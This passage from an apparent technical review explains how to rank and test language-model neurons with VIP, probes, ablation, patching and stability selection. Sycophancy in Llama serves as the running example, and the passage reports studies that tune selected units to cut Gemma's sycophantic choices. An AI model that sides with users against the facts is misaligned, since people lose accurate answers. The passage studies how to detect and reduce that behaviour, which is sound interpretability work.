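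$$\mathrm{SR}_j = \frac{\rho_j^2}{1-\rho_j^2}\,.$$

Chemists usually describe the step as a target projection because it reduces all the components to the one direction that best explains the label. *Bioactive compound identification without fractionation* describes it this way.

| Unit | VIP, two components | Coefficient | Selectivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
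| 3 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0 |

Units 3 and 4 improve the prediction but don't correlate with it, so their selectivity ratio is zero. The simulations by Biancolillo and colleagues show the same trade-off on a larger scale. They included variables related only to the label, variables with both relevant and irrelevant structure, variables with irrelevant structure alone, and noise. VIP found more of the variables related only to the label than the selectivity ratio did. In most of the procedures they tried, the selectivity ratio excluded almost all of those with irrelevant structure. It also gave the best predictions when they built it into a model that fits two blocks of variables in sequence. But when they selected variables from each block separately beforehand, the selectivity ratio kept about a third of the irrelevant variables in the second block.

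The ratio also needs a cut-off, and Biancolillo and colleagues used either an $F$-test or the mean ratio over all variables. Liland's package also includes a related score, the significance multivariate correlation, with a cut-off from the $F$-distribution. Formulas like these don't account for having searched thousands of units for a good direction, so for neurons it is safer to set the cut-off using shuffled labels.

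The selectivity ratio may add little to plain correlation when a table has far more units than texts. With 80 neurons for every text, PLS can easily reproduce the training labels almost exactly, so a unit's correlation with the predicted labels is close to its correlation with the actual ones. A researcher who wants the ratio to reflect more than the training correlations can compute it from predictions for held-out texts.

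### No direct evidence yet for language models

A limited search found no study that computes VIP scores for the neurons, residual-stream coordinates, attention heads or SAE features of a language model. The nearest result was *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026), which applies PLS to the properties of human languages. The rows are ten languages, the columns are features such as the complexity of their word forms, and the labels are the model's surprisal (how badly it predicts text) at 28 degrees of word-order scrambling. Two components explained 97% of the variance in languages left out of the fit. This result concerns which languages a model learns easily, so it doesn't show which units inside the model matter. The earlier studies of numeric properties did apply PLS to activations, but they didn't score single units.

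The algebra of VIP holds for any table, including one of activations. But in practice VIP has been used on tables with hundreds or thousands of columns, often with a substantial share of relevant variables, and it may not work as well on 229,376 neurons. It is also untested whether the second and later components move more useful neurons up the list, or mostly neurons like units 3 and 4. To find out, a researcher could rank the same neurons by VIP and by plain correlation, take those that rank high on only one list, and change their activations to see which ones affect Llama's answer.

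## Checking the ranking against other methods and by intervention

VIP is one of several methods that can rank neurons from the same activations. Comparing the rankings takes little computation and shows which neurons rank highly only because of the method used. Only an intervention can show whether the neurons affect the model's answer.

### Rival rankings

Average precision treats each unit as a detector. The researcher sorts the texts by the unit's activation, highest first, and checks how early the texts with the concept appear. If $n_1$ texts have the concept,

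$$\mathrm{AP}_j = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{r\,:\,y_{(r)}=1}\frac{\text{texts with the concept among the first } r}{r},$$

where $y_{(r)}$ is the label of the text in position $r$. If five texts come out in the order yes, yes, no, yes, no, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92. Researchers sometimes call the units with the highest scores "expert" units. A neuron with the same activations but the opposite sign would reverse the order and score 0.53, whereas VIP gives both neurons the same score. Average precision depends only on the order of the activations, so a few extreme values can't distort it as they can distort a correlation. It needs a yes/no label, so the researcher would have to cut the graded sycophancy label at some threshold.

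In 2023, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues compared six ranking methods in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*. The simplest is Probeless, which scores a unit by its average activation on texts with the concept minus its average on the others. For a yes/no label, these scores are proportional to the first PLS weight vector, so if activations are standardised, sorting units by the absolute value of their scores gives the same ranking as one-component VIP. The two rankings can differ if VIP uses more components or Probeless uses raw activations.

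A penalised probe ranks units by the size of their coefficients $\theta_j$. The elastic net chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i\mid\mathbf{x}_i) + \lambda_1\sum_j|\theta_j| + \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2 .$$

With $\lambda_2 = 0$ this is the lasso, and with $\lambda_1 = 0$ it is a ridge probe. The $\lambda_1$ penalty sets most coefficients to zero, so it favors units that add information the others lack, but noise can affect which of several near-identical units it keeps. The $\lambda_2$ penalty spreads weight over correlated units.

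Sparse probing with $k$ units looks for the set of $k$ units that together predict the concept best. The 229,376 neurons in the sycophancy example form 26 billion pairs, so researchers usually add one unit at a time, keeping whichever improves the prediction most. One of the methods in Fan and colleagues' comparison does this with a Gaussian model of the activations. Twenty steps would still take 4.6 million small fits, so it helps to narrow the candidates to about a thousand first. A neuron ranked second on the VIP list may never enter the set if it carries the same information as the neuron ranked first.

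Attribution methods score a unit by its effect on the output. In *NEAT* (2025), Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra looked for neurons behind hate speech in GPT-2 Large. They averaged the last-layer activations of 2,000 hateful sentences into one vector, fed it to the model as an input embedding, and switched off each neuron in turn. A neuron's score is

$$E_j = \sum_{t\in T}\left|\log p^{(j)}(t) - \log p(t)\right|,$$

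where $T$ is a list of hate-related words, $p(t)$ is the model's probability for word $t$, and $p^{(j)}(t)$ is the probability with neuron $j$ switched off. The single averaged vector means one run per neuron instead of one per neuron and sentence. The method also sends the altered layer output straight to the final normalisation and the logits. It therefore misses any effect that a neuron has through later layers, which is a serious gap for neurons in the middle of the network.

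For sycophancy, the natural score is the average change in the label $y$ when neuron $j$ takes the value it had under the neutral prompt. Computing this exactly would take 661 million runs, one for each neuron and text. A gradient gives an approximation,

$$A_{ij} \approx \left(x_{ij} - x_{ij}^{\text{neutral}}\right)\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_{ij}},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the raw activation. One forward and one backward pass per text produce it for all neurons at once. The approximation is poor when a neuron's effect is far from proportional to its activation, and different texts can have different top neurons.

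| Method | What it rewards | Where it should differ from VIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | High activation when the concept is present | Ranks low the neurons that become less active; ignores outliers |
| Probeless | A large gap between the two group averages | Same order as one-component VIP on standardised neurons |
| Lasso or elastic-net probe | Information that other neurons lack | Drops some or all near-copies |
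| Sparse probing | A small set that predicts well together | Skips neurons that repeat earlier choices |
| Ablation or gradient attribution | An effect on the output | Ignores neurons that track the concept without influencing the answer |

### How far the rankings agree

Fan and colleagues had no list of correct neurons to check rankings against. The usual substitute was to train a classifier on the selected units and measure its accuracy, but they showed that this is a weak test. For parts of speech in BERT, an older language model, a classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen units was 81% accurate, and one trained on 100 was 92% accurate. Accuracy also favours ranking methods that are themselves classifiers.

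They used voting theory, hypothesizing that units chosen by several methods are more likely to be informative. They studied three models, each with 12 layers of 768 units, where a unit is a coordinate of a layer's output, not an MLP neuron. For each grammatical or semantic category, each method nominated its top 10, 30 and 50 units. One measure is the average Jaccard overlap between a method's set and those of the other methods. The other is each method's overlap with a single list that pools all the lists, with more points for units ranked higher.

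| Method (BERT, parts of speech) | Mean overlap with other methods | Overlap with pooled list | Accuracy with top 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.27 | 0.53 | 92% |
| Elastic net | 0.26 | 0.51 | – |
| Lasso | 0.24 | 0.47 | 93% |
| Ridge | 0.18 | 0.36 | 95% |
| Thresholded activation | 0.16 | 0.37 | 91% |
| Gaussian, one unit at a time | 0.09 | 0.17 | – |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.02 | 81% |

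Thresholded activation marks the texts where a unit exceeds a high percentile and computes their Jaccard overlap with the texts that contain the concept.

The study's best-known finding, that the methods share over 60% of their top units, holds only for the pairs that overlap most. Probeless and the elastic net shared 66% in BERT's first layer, and the elastic net and the lasso shared up to 64%. These percentages count shared units as a fraction of one list, and an overlap of 66% is equivalent to a Jaccard similarity of only 0.49. Ridge shared at most 29% with any other method, and the average overlaps in the table are much lower than 60%.

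Probeless was the most consistent method. For parts of speech, it had the highest overlap with the pooled list in eight of the nine combinations of model and layer, and the elastic net was slightly ahead in the ninth. The overlap of Probeless also fell less in the last layer. In BERT, the elastic net's overlap fell from 0.54 to 0.39, while that of Probeless fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to strong correlations among last-layer units. Because Probeless is so similar to one-component VIP, these results come closest to comparing VIP with other rankings inside language models.

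### Why agreement is not proof

Fan and colleagues warn that similar methods can form a "lobby" that outvotes a different one. Three of their six methods were logistic probes that differed only in the penalty, and heavily penalised probes also produce rankings close to those of Probeless. Ridge had the highest accuracy in the table but only middling agreement with the other methods, so the best method by accuracy would not be the best by agreement.

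All the methods that use labels are also based on the same table, so its faults affect all of them. Neurons that detect firm wording, or that correlate with the label by chance, can rank high in every list.

Random lists are therefore too easy a baseline. A fairer baseline is the overlap between the two methods' lists when both are run on the same labels, shuffled across questions. One-component VIP and a $t$-test would agree perfectly even on shuffled labels. Only agreement beyond this baseline is evidence about the model, and it is evidence of how well neurons track the label, not of whether the model uses them. The neurons on which two methods disagree are often more useful, because intervening on them can show which method was right.

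### How to run the intervention test

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes what a neuron contributes on a particular text. Setting the activation to zero is common, but zero may be a value the neuron rarely takes. Mean ablation replaces the activation $h_j$ with its average $\bar{h}_j$ over a reference set. If $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the neuron's column in $W_{\text{down}}$, the residual stream changes from $\mathbf{r}$ to

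$$\mathbf{r} + (\bar{h}_j - h_j)\,\mathbf{w}_j .$$

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out that the average activation isn't neutral in meaning. Averaging the activations for high and low confidence doesn't produce medium confidence, just as averaging the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't produce "mediocre". Mean ablation removes information about the text at hand, so a change in the answer shows that the answer depended on this information, but not which way the neuron was shifting the answer.

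Rescaling multiplies the activation by a factor such as 0.5 or 2. A steady response over several factors is better evidence than a response at one extreme setting. Patching copies the activation from another run. For sycophancy, the researcher can run Llama with and without the user's suggestion, then copy the selected neurons' values from the run without the suggestion into the run with it. Each neuron then has a value it took on the same question. Adding a PLS direction to the residual stream, as Heinzerling and Inui did for birth years, tests the direction but can't show which units matter.

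The next requirement is a comparison with random neurons. In *Context Copying Modulation*, for example, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the model continued with the stated answer, the remembered one (France) or something else. They then mean-ablated a few last-layer neurons known to affect confidence (12 in the small model Phi-1.5) and repeated the test with 100 random sets of the same size.

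In Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that were originally neither stated nor remembered switched to the stated answer, compared with 0.3% for random sets. Only 0.4% of the answers that originally came from memory switched to the stated answer, compared with 0.2% for random sets. For three of the five models, the share of answers that changed category was at about the 99th percentile of the random sets. For Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, it was at the 91st and 92.5th percentiles ($p$-values of about 0.10 and 0.08). The effect seems real in some models, but it is small, and detecting it required comparison with the random sets.

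Matching the number of neurons isn't enough, because some neurons have a much larger output than others and removing them disturbs everything. A suitable measure of size is

$$d_j = s_j\,\|\mathbf{w}_j\| ,$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the neuron's activation. This is the typical length of the change that mean ablation makes to the residual stream. For each selected neuron, the researcher draws a control from the same layer with a similar $d_j$. For patching, the typical difference between the two runs should replace $s_j$.

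The last requirement is to measure abilities that the intervention should not change. Suppressing just one of Patel and colleagues' uncertainty features, for example, cut accuracy by ten points. For sycophancy, the researcher should check accuracy under neutral prompts, agreement with users who are right, and prediction of ordinary text. If the model now disagrees with users who are right, the intervention has removed agreement in general.

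For the sycophancy example, a reasonable plan is to patch the top 20, 100 and 500 neurons on the 240 test questions and compare each set with 200 matched random sets. If $y$ falls from 2.77 to 1.94 on the question about (B) and (D), the patch has removed 30% of the shift towards the user's suggestion. If no random set removes more than 5% on average over the test questions, and the model's other abilities stay about the same, the top neurons contribute to sycophancy.

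### Tuning the neurons that predict sycophancy

O'Brien and colleagues changed the weights attached to their selected units instead of the activations. They passed the inputs of several MLP layers through SAEs, took each feature's maximum activation over the text, and trained one linear probe on the features from all the layers. They then used the SAEs' decoders to convert the probe's weights into one score per coordinate. They kept the highest-scoring coordinates, about 3% of the total, that together made up 20% of the total absolute score. When they fine-tuned the model on non-sycophantic replies, they updated only the weights attached to these coordinates by masking all other gradients to zero.

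In Gemma-2-2B, the share of sycophantic choices fell on two topics and rose on politics. The same happened in the larger Gemma-2-9B. Lower values are better in every row below.

| Test (Gemma-2-9B) | Before tuning | Units chosen through SAEs | Units chosen from raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic choices, language processing research | 98.6% | 83.4% | 79.9% |
| Sycophantic choices, philosophy | 98.7% | 60.8% | 69.6% |
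| Sycophantic choices, politics | 74.2% | 86.1% | 92.2% |
| Sycophantic choices, open-ended prompts | 33.3% | 44.4% | 29.6% |
| Mirroring the user's position | 4.25 | 1.80 | 1.51 |
| Accepting delusional statements | 3.00 | 3.43 | 2.20 |

Selecting units through SAEs worked better in the philosophy and politics tests, while using raw activations worked better in the other four. The probes' accuracy doesn't show which method is better either, because the paper reports the raw-activation probe's accuracy as 100% in one place and about 60% in another.

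Tuning about 3% of the coordinates can change how often the model sides with the user, but without a comparison with random coordinates from the same layers, the results don't show that the ranking found the right 3%. The training replies teach the model not to be sycophantic, and tuning a random 3% might work almost as well. Tuning 48 attention heads by an earlier method changed the first three figures by less than one point, but that method also used different training data, so it can't replace a matched control. O'Brien and colleagues mention that tuning a few neurons can easily cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities, but their benchmarks measure only sycophancy.

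### Moving a probe without moving the text

In *Psychological Concept Neurons* (April 2026), Harada and Hamada directly tested whether controlling a model's internal units also controls what it writes. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire and asked it to name the "Big Five" trait, such as extraversion, that each statement describes. The task is about recognising traits and doesn't involve the model's own personality.

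The researchers ranked MLP neurons by average precision for each trait. To push the model towards a trait, they set the trait's top 30% of neurons to the 99th percentile of their values on that trait's statements. To push the model away from the correct trait, they set that trait's neurons to the 1st percentile of their values on other statements.

When they did both in layer 16, the prediction of a linear probe on the activations switched to the intended trait in over 80% of cases for some traits, and rarely to a third trait. Suppression alone mostly scattered the probe's predictions over the other traits. The same intervention in layer 16 had almost no effect on the trait the model named. To change the generated word, they had to intervene on the top 30% of neurons in the whole model, almost 138,000, and even then they succeeded only about 50% of the time for the best traits. Extraversion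 was the easiest to induce. Attempts to induce agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced "extraversion" instead, and attempts to induce conscientiousness or open-mindedness had little effect.

The strong effect on the probe is limited evidence that the model uses these neurons. The probe reads the residual stream, which includes the neurons' output, so setting thousands of them to values typical of extraversion would probably change the probe's output whether or not later layers use them. The study also doesn't describe altering random sets of neurons for comparison or testing the model's other abilities. Without the random sets, some of the 50% could come from disturbing the model, although that alone would not explain why the model often moved to the intended trait.

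### Why a predictive unit can have no effect

Redundancy could explain the weak effect on the text. Suppose 20 neurons in different layers carry the user's suggestion, and later layers respond fully as long as at least five of them are active. The effect then appears only when at least 16 are removed, so ablating them one at a time would wrongly make all 20 seem irrelevant. Patel and colleagues screened their error features one at a time, so redundancy could account for some of the near-zero effects they found. Harada and Hamada also suggest that processing elsewhere in the model compensates for the altered neurons.

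The other explanation is that the model doesn't use the unit for this behaviour. A neuron near the end of the network may respond to the answer letter that Llama's earlier layers have already determined. It would predict sycophancy almost perfectly, but removing it would change nothing. A neuron can also write in a direction that no later component reads. A probe can still easily detect what the neuron writes, because it can read any direction in the activations.

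Ablating larger and larger sets helps to distinguish redundant neurons from unused ones, because only redundant neurons should show an effect once the set is large enough. The sets should span several layers, because copies of the signal may lie outside the layer under study. The jump from almost no effect in layer 16 to about 50% across the whole model fits redundancy better than disuse. But the whole-model intervention was also about 32 times as large, so the evidence is weak without matched controls.

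### Neurons that regulate confidence

A ranking by label could miss neurons that have a causal effect, and the best example comes from research on uncertainty. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a handful of last-layer neurons called entropy neurons. The researchers found them without concept labels, by looking for neurons with large output weights but almost the same direct effect on every token's logit. That direct effect barely changes the probabilities, because adding a constant to all logits leaves them unchanged.

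Entropy neurons act through the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size before the model computes the logits. They make the stream larger in directions that barely affect the logits, so the division shrinks the rest of the stream and, with it, the logits. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88%. Halving both logits reduces this to 73%, so the model is less confident but still prefers the same token.

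One experiment applied mean ablation to six entropy neurons and 100 random ones in GPT-2 Small, once normally and once with the normalisation held at its original scale. Ablating the random neurons changed the model's loss by about the same amount in both conditions. For the entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Attribution methods that treat the normalisation as fixed would therefore underestimate the effect of these neurons.

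The effect was strongest on repeated text, where GPT-2 Small was given 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Its predictions became much more confident during the repetition, because attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. Capping one entropy neuron at its average value from the first half cut the output entropy by up to 70%. This neuron seems to work as a hedge. On ordinary text, it slightly increases the loss on correct predictions and prevents very large losses on confident, wrong ones.

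*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) later supported the causal effect in tests of newer models on questions about a given passage. Ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer hardly changed it. Induction heads made correct answers more probable but also activated the entropy neurons, so an answer copied correctly from the passage could still look uncertain. Output entropy is therefore a less reliable concept label when the model answers from a supplied text. Reducing the entropy score when induction heads were active improved detection of Llama-2-13B's unsupported answers, raising the AUROC on one dataset from 0.62 to 0.73.

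Other results limit what the entropy neurons explain. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without the normalisation. The entropy neurons became inactive, yet the loss on held-out text rose by only 0.03 to 0.10. The largest model became extremely overconfident on a few sequences, which would fit the idea that these neurons normally moderate its confidence, although the fine-tuning may have had other side effects. In the original GPT-2 Small, attributions that held the normalisation fixed were off by about 49% on average for attention heads, so holding it fixed can also distort attributions for components other than entropy neurons.

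*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their chat versions, and concluded that these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence. The comparison used the neurons' weights, not how active they are. It also considered only the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights. Tighidet and colleagues found that the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B have relatively small output weights, so the comparison may have missed some entropy neurons.

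### How a causal unit can rank low

An entropy neuron increases entropy, but it may correlate negatively with an entropy label on repeated text, because the copying that activates the neuron also makes the model more confident. In GPT-2 Small, the neuron with the 70% effect was more active in the second half of the text, where entropy was lower. Its correlation with entropy across those tokens would probably be negative, although capping the neuron showed that it raises entropy.

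The two influences can even cancel. Let $c$ be the strength of copying and let the neuron's activation be $n = c + e$, where $c$ and $e$ are independent with variance 1. If copying lowers entropy by $2c$ and the neuron raises it by $n$, then

$$H = -2c + n = -c + e, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(n, H) = -1 + 1 = 0 .$$

The neuron has no correlation with entropy, so Probeless and one-component VIP rank it last. If another unit in the table records $c$, a ridge or elastic-net probe with a light penalty would find the neuron, as would VIP with a second component. If the table contains only $c$ and $n$, their VIP scores are 1.41 and 0 with one component, and both 1 with two.

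This same compensation gave units 3 and 4 their scores in the four-unit example. It seemed to be a drawback there because those units didn't respond to the concept, but here it brings up a neuron that changes the output. We can distinguish the two cases by intervening, but not from the regression alone.

Any ranking based on labels will miss some causal neurons. A neuron with nearly the same activation on all texts can't correlate with any label, although the model may depend on it. Mean ablation would miss it too, because replacing its activation with the average barely changes it. Zeroing it may have a large effect, but a neuron that is always on probably supports many behaviours, so removing it could damage neutral answers as much as sycophantic ones. A neuron that matters for only a few questions is also easy to miss, because both its correlation over all 2,880 texts and its average effect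 will be small. To find it, the researcher would have to look at the effects question by question.

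## Measuring the stability of a ranking

The tests above use a fixed list of neurons, but a different sample of questions might have produced a different list. A neuron that makes the top 100 in only one sample is a poor choice for a monitor or an edit. There are several ways to measure how well two lists agree. Each captures a different aspect of agreement, so the same two lists can look almost identical on one measure and unrelated on another.

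### Comparing two lists

Spearman's correlation measures whether units keep their positions over the whole list. If unit $j$ is at position $a_j$ in one list of $p$ units and at position $b_j$ in the other, with no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j (a_j - b_j)^2}{p(p^2-1)} .$$

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of units that come in the same order in both lists, minus the share that come in opposite orders. In both measures, a swap at the bottom of the list counts as much as a swap at the top.

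A researcher who will only use the top $k$ units can compare the two top-$k$ sets. If they share $r$ units, the Jaccard overlap is $r/(2k-r)$. Two random sets would also share some units, $k^2/p$ on average, and the Kuncheva index subtracts this amount:

$$\text{Kuncheva index} = \frac{r - k^2/p}{k - k^2/p} .$$

Suppose two top-100 sets from 10,000 units share 20 units. Together they contain 180 different units, so the Jaccard overlap is 20/180 = 0.11. Two random sets of 100 would share 100²/10,000 = 1 unit on average, so the Kuncheva index is (20 − 1)/(100 − 1) = 0.19. The index is higher mostly because it divides by roughly 100 instead of 180. Without the correction for chance, it would be 20/100 = 0.20. The correction matters more for large sets. Two random sets of 5,000 units out of 10,000 have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.33 and a Kuncheva index of about 0.

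As Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2020) note, most stability measures apply only to sets of selected units, and others only to complete lists. Rank-biased overlap is a compromise. It takes the share $A_d$ of units that the two lists have in common among their first $d$, for every depth $d$, and gives shallow depths more weight:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-\theta)\sum_{d\ge 1}\theta^{\,d-1}A_d .$$

The researcher chooses $\theta$ between 0 and 1. With $\theta = 0.99$, the first 100 positions carry about 85% of the weight.

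Two extreme cases with 10,000 units show how much the measures can differ. In the first, the top 100 units swap ranks with the next 100 and nothing else changes. In the second, the top 100 keep their ranks and the remaining 9,900 are in random order.

| Measure | Question it answers | Top 100 trade places with next 100 | Top 100 fixed, rest random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | Do units keep their positions? | 1.00 | 0.03 |
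| Kendall | Do pairs of units keep their order? | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Jaccard, top 100 | How much of the top set is the same? | 0 | 1 |
| Kuncheva, top 100 | How much is the same, beyond chance? | −0.01 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap | Do the lists agree, especially near the top? | 0.26 | 0.85 |

In the case where the top 100 trade places, a researcher who reported only Spearman's correlation would call the ranking perfectly stable, even though the top 100 would be a completely new set of units. The correlation can also be high simply because the researcher didn't standardise the activations. Units with tiny activations then end up at the bottom of every list, which raises the correlation regardless of what happens at the top.

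The case where the top of the ranking stays fixed is closer to the sycophancy example, because the order of irrelevant neurons is mostly chance. If 200 of the 229,376 neurons were relevant and always came first, and the rest were in random order, Spearman's correlation would be only about 0.003.

### Comparing many lists

With more than two lists, the simplest summary is each unit's selection frequency, the share of lists in which it ranks in the top $k$. Unlike the measures above, selection frequency has a separate value for each unit. A unit that ranks in the top $k$ in 95 of 100 lists is a safer choice than one that does so in 40.

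Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, turn these frequencies into one number. Let $f_j$ be the selection frequency of unit $j$ over $M$ lists, and let $\bar{k}$ be the average number of selected units. Then

$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_j s_j^2}{\frac{\bar k}{p}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{p}\right)}, \qquad s_j^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,f_j(1-f_j).$$

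The variance $s_j^2$ is zero for a unit that is in every list or in none, and largest for a unit that is in half of them. The denominator is the average variance under random selection. $\hat\Phi$ is therefore 1 when all the lists contain the same units, and 0 on average when the lists are chosen at random.

In the example, the 20 shared units have no variance, and the 160 units in only one of the two sets each have a variance of 0.5. The average variance over all 10,000 units is 0.008 and the denominator is 0.0099, which again gives $\hat\Phi = 0.19$. For sets of equal size, the measure equals the average Kuncheva index over all pairs of lists. It also works when the sets differ in size, as they do for the lasso, and it comes with a confidence interval. Nogueira and colleagues checked 15 earlier measures against five properties they consider essential and found that none had all five, though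 Jaccard overlap lacks only correction for chance.

The formula for the interval is long but simplifies when every list has exactly $k$ units. Let $m_i$ be the average selection frequency of the units in list $i$, which is high if the list is typical. The standard error is then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{2}{M(1-k/p)}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{M}(m_i-\bar m)^2},$$

and the 95% interval is $\hat\Phi \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$. With 100 lists whose $m_i$ have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.01 and the interval extends 0.02 to either side. In simulations with 100 lists, nominal 95% intervals contained the true stability about 94% of the time. To compare two ranking methods, the researcher divides the difference between their stabilities by the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, and treats the result as standard normal.

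The theory assumes the lists are independent. Lists from bootstrap samples all come from the same texts, so drawing more of them narrows the interval without adding data. A narrow interval means the researcher has resampled often enough, but new texts could still give a quite different list.

Nogueira and colleagues suggest calling values below 0.40 poor and values above 0.75 excellent. They borrow this scale from studies of agreement between human raters, because with two categories their measure equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of such agreement. Here each list corresponds to a rater, and the two categories are selected and not selected units. The scale is only a convention, and it doesn't account for how much data the researcher had.

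The right measure also depends on how the researcher combines the lists. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown prove in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho* that Spearman's correlation is the natural measure of stability if the final ranking comes from averaging each unit's position over all the resamples.

### A noise ceiling, then one change at a time

A Kuncheva index of 0.45 between the lists from two datasets could mean that sycophancy involves partly different neurons in each, or that both lists are noisy. To tell these apart, the researcher needs to know how well two lists agree when only the sample of questions changes.

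For the sycophancy example, the researcher splits the 720 training questions into two halves of 360 questions (1,440 texts) each, keeping all versions of a question in the same half. The researcher then standardises, fits and scores separately in each half, which produces two ranked lists. The agreement between the two lists, averaged over about 50 random splits, is the noise ceiling.

The halves must not overlap, because shared questions would give the two lists some of the same chance errors and make their agreement too high. Two halves drawn independently would have about half of their questions in common, and two bootstrap samples would have about 63% in common.

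Each later comparison changes one factor and leaves everything else alone, including the number of texts and the use of separate questions.

| Factor | Lists to compare | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| None (the ceiling) | Half A and half B | All versions of a question stay together |
| Dataset | 360 questions from each dataset | The same knowledge filter and wording for both |
| Prompt wording | Half A with the old wording, half B with the new | The same questions in both would share chance errors |
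| Analysis seed | Half A with one seed, half B with another | PLS has no random step, so only the sampling can matter |
| Checkpoint | Half A on one checkpoint, half B on the other | The labels may change too, because they come from the model's answers |

Suppose the ceiling is 0.60, the agreement across datasets is 0.45 and the agreement across wordings is 0.57. Changing the dataset then lowers agreement by 0.15, and changing the wording lowers it by 0.03. Agreement across datasets is 0.55 short of perfect, but 0.40 of that shortfall would exist even if the dataset stayed the same. Without the ceiling, a reader would attribute the whole 0.55 to the change of dataset.

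The second dataset needs its own ceiling, because its labels may be noisier. If one ceiling is 0.60 and the other is 0.40, their geometric mean, 0.49, is a fair reference point. This is the classical correction for unreliable measurements when the scores are correlations, but it's only a rough guide for overlaps between top-$k$ sets.

A permutation test can show whether a drop in overlap is larger than chance would produce. The researcher pools the questions from both datasets, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the overlap between the groups' lists. Repeating this many times gives the range of overlaps to expect if the dataset made no difference.

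The checkpoint comparison works unchanged for a model and its fine-tuned version, but for separately trained models the researcher would first have to match their units. It's also worth deciding beforehand whether to recompute the labels for each checkpoint or keep one set. With recomputed labels, a difference between the rankings could come from changes in the neurons, changes in which questions make the model give in, or both.

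A ceiling computed from half the data underestimates how stable the list from all 720 questions is. If the ceiling is close to zero, the comparisons are uninformative, because agreement can hardly fall any further.

### Stability selection

Selection frequencies can also improve the list. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) propose repeatedly sampling a random half of the data, selecting variables using each sample, and keeping those selected in at least a fraction $\pi$ of the samples. They find that 100 samples are enough in practice and that values of $\pi$ between 0.6 and 0.9 give similar results.

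They also prove a limit on the number of mistakes. If each draw selects $q$ of $p$ variables on average, the number $V$ of irrelevant variables that end up on the list satisfies

$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p} .$$

In a pair of disjoint halves, an irrelevant variable has a probability of at most $q/p$ of being in the top $q$ of one half, and at most $(q/p)^2$ of being in the top $q$ of both. A variable that reaches a threshold of 0.9 is outside the top $q$ in at most 10% of the halves. It is therefore outside the top $q$ of at least one half in at most 20% of the pairs, and in the top $q$ of both in at least 80%. By Markov's inequality, an irrelevant variable reaches the threshold with probability at most $(q/p)^2/0.8$. Summing over at most $p$ irrelevant variables gives the bound.

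With 229,376 neurons, a top-100 list from each half and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 10,000/(0.8 × 229,376) = 0.05 irrelevant neurons. The bound stays below 1 for lists of up to 428 neurons from each half. Unlike the bootstrap intervals described earlier, this calculation accounts for the search through all the neurons.

An experiment on bacterial genes shows the benefit of ranking by selection frequency. Meinshausen and Bühlmann looked for genes related to vitamin B2 production, using measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 samples. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across samples, so that only those six could be relevant. In an ordinary lasso fit, three of the six stood out from the shuffled genes, and the penalty chosen by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. When they sorted genes by selection frequency, the top four were all unshuffled. Adding random variation to the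 penalties put all six ahead of every shuffled gene. The data had about 36 genes per sample, a less extreme ratio than the 80 columns per row in the sycophancy example, but a similar problem.

The bound depends on two assumptions. The first is that the selection method does no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept. The second is exchangeability, which *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains as each noise variable having the same selection probability. Neurons probably violate this, because an irrelevant neuron that responds to the subject of the question is more likely to be selected than one that responds to nothing in these texts. The bound held up well when Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested it on real data, but they did not test it on activations.

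Shah and Samworth removed the need for both assumptions, as *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) always uses both halves of each split and shows that the original bound then holds even with a single pair. Its own bounds limit the number of selected variables that the base method would rarely choose, instead of the number of selected noise variables, so noise doesn't have to be defined. A neuron that detects firm wording may be near the top in every half, and no version of stability selection would remove it. Selection frequency can show that a neuron's place on the list isn't an accident of sampling, but the controls on wording, topic and length are needed to show that the neuron tracks sycophancy.

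All of these results also assume independent rows, so the researcher should again draw whole questions.

### Correlated units swap places

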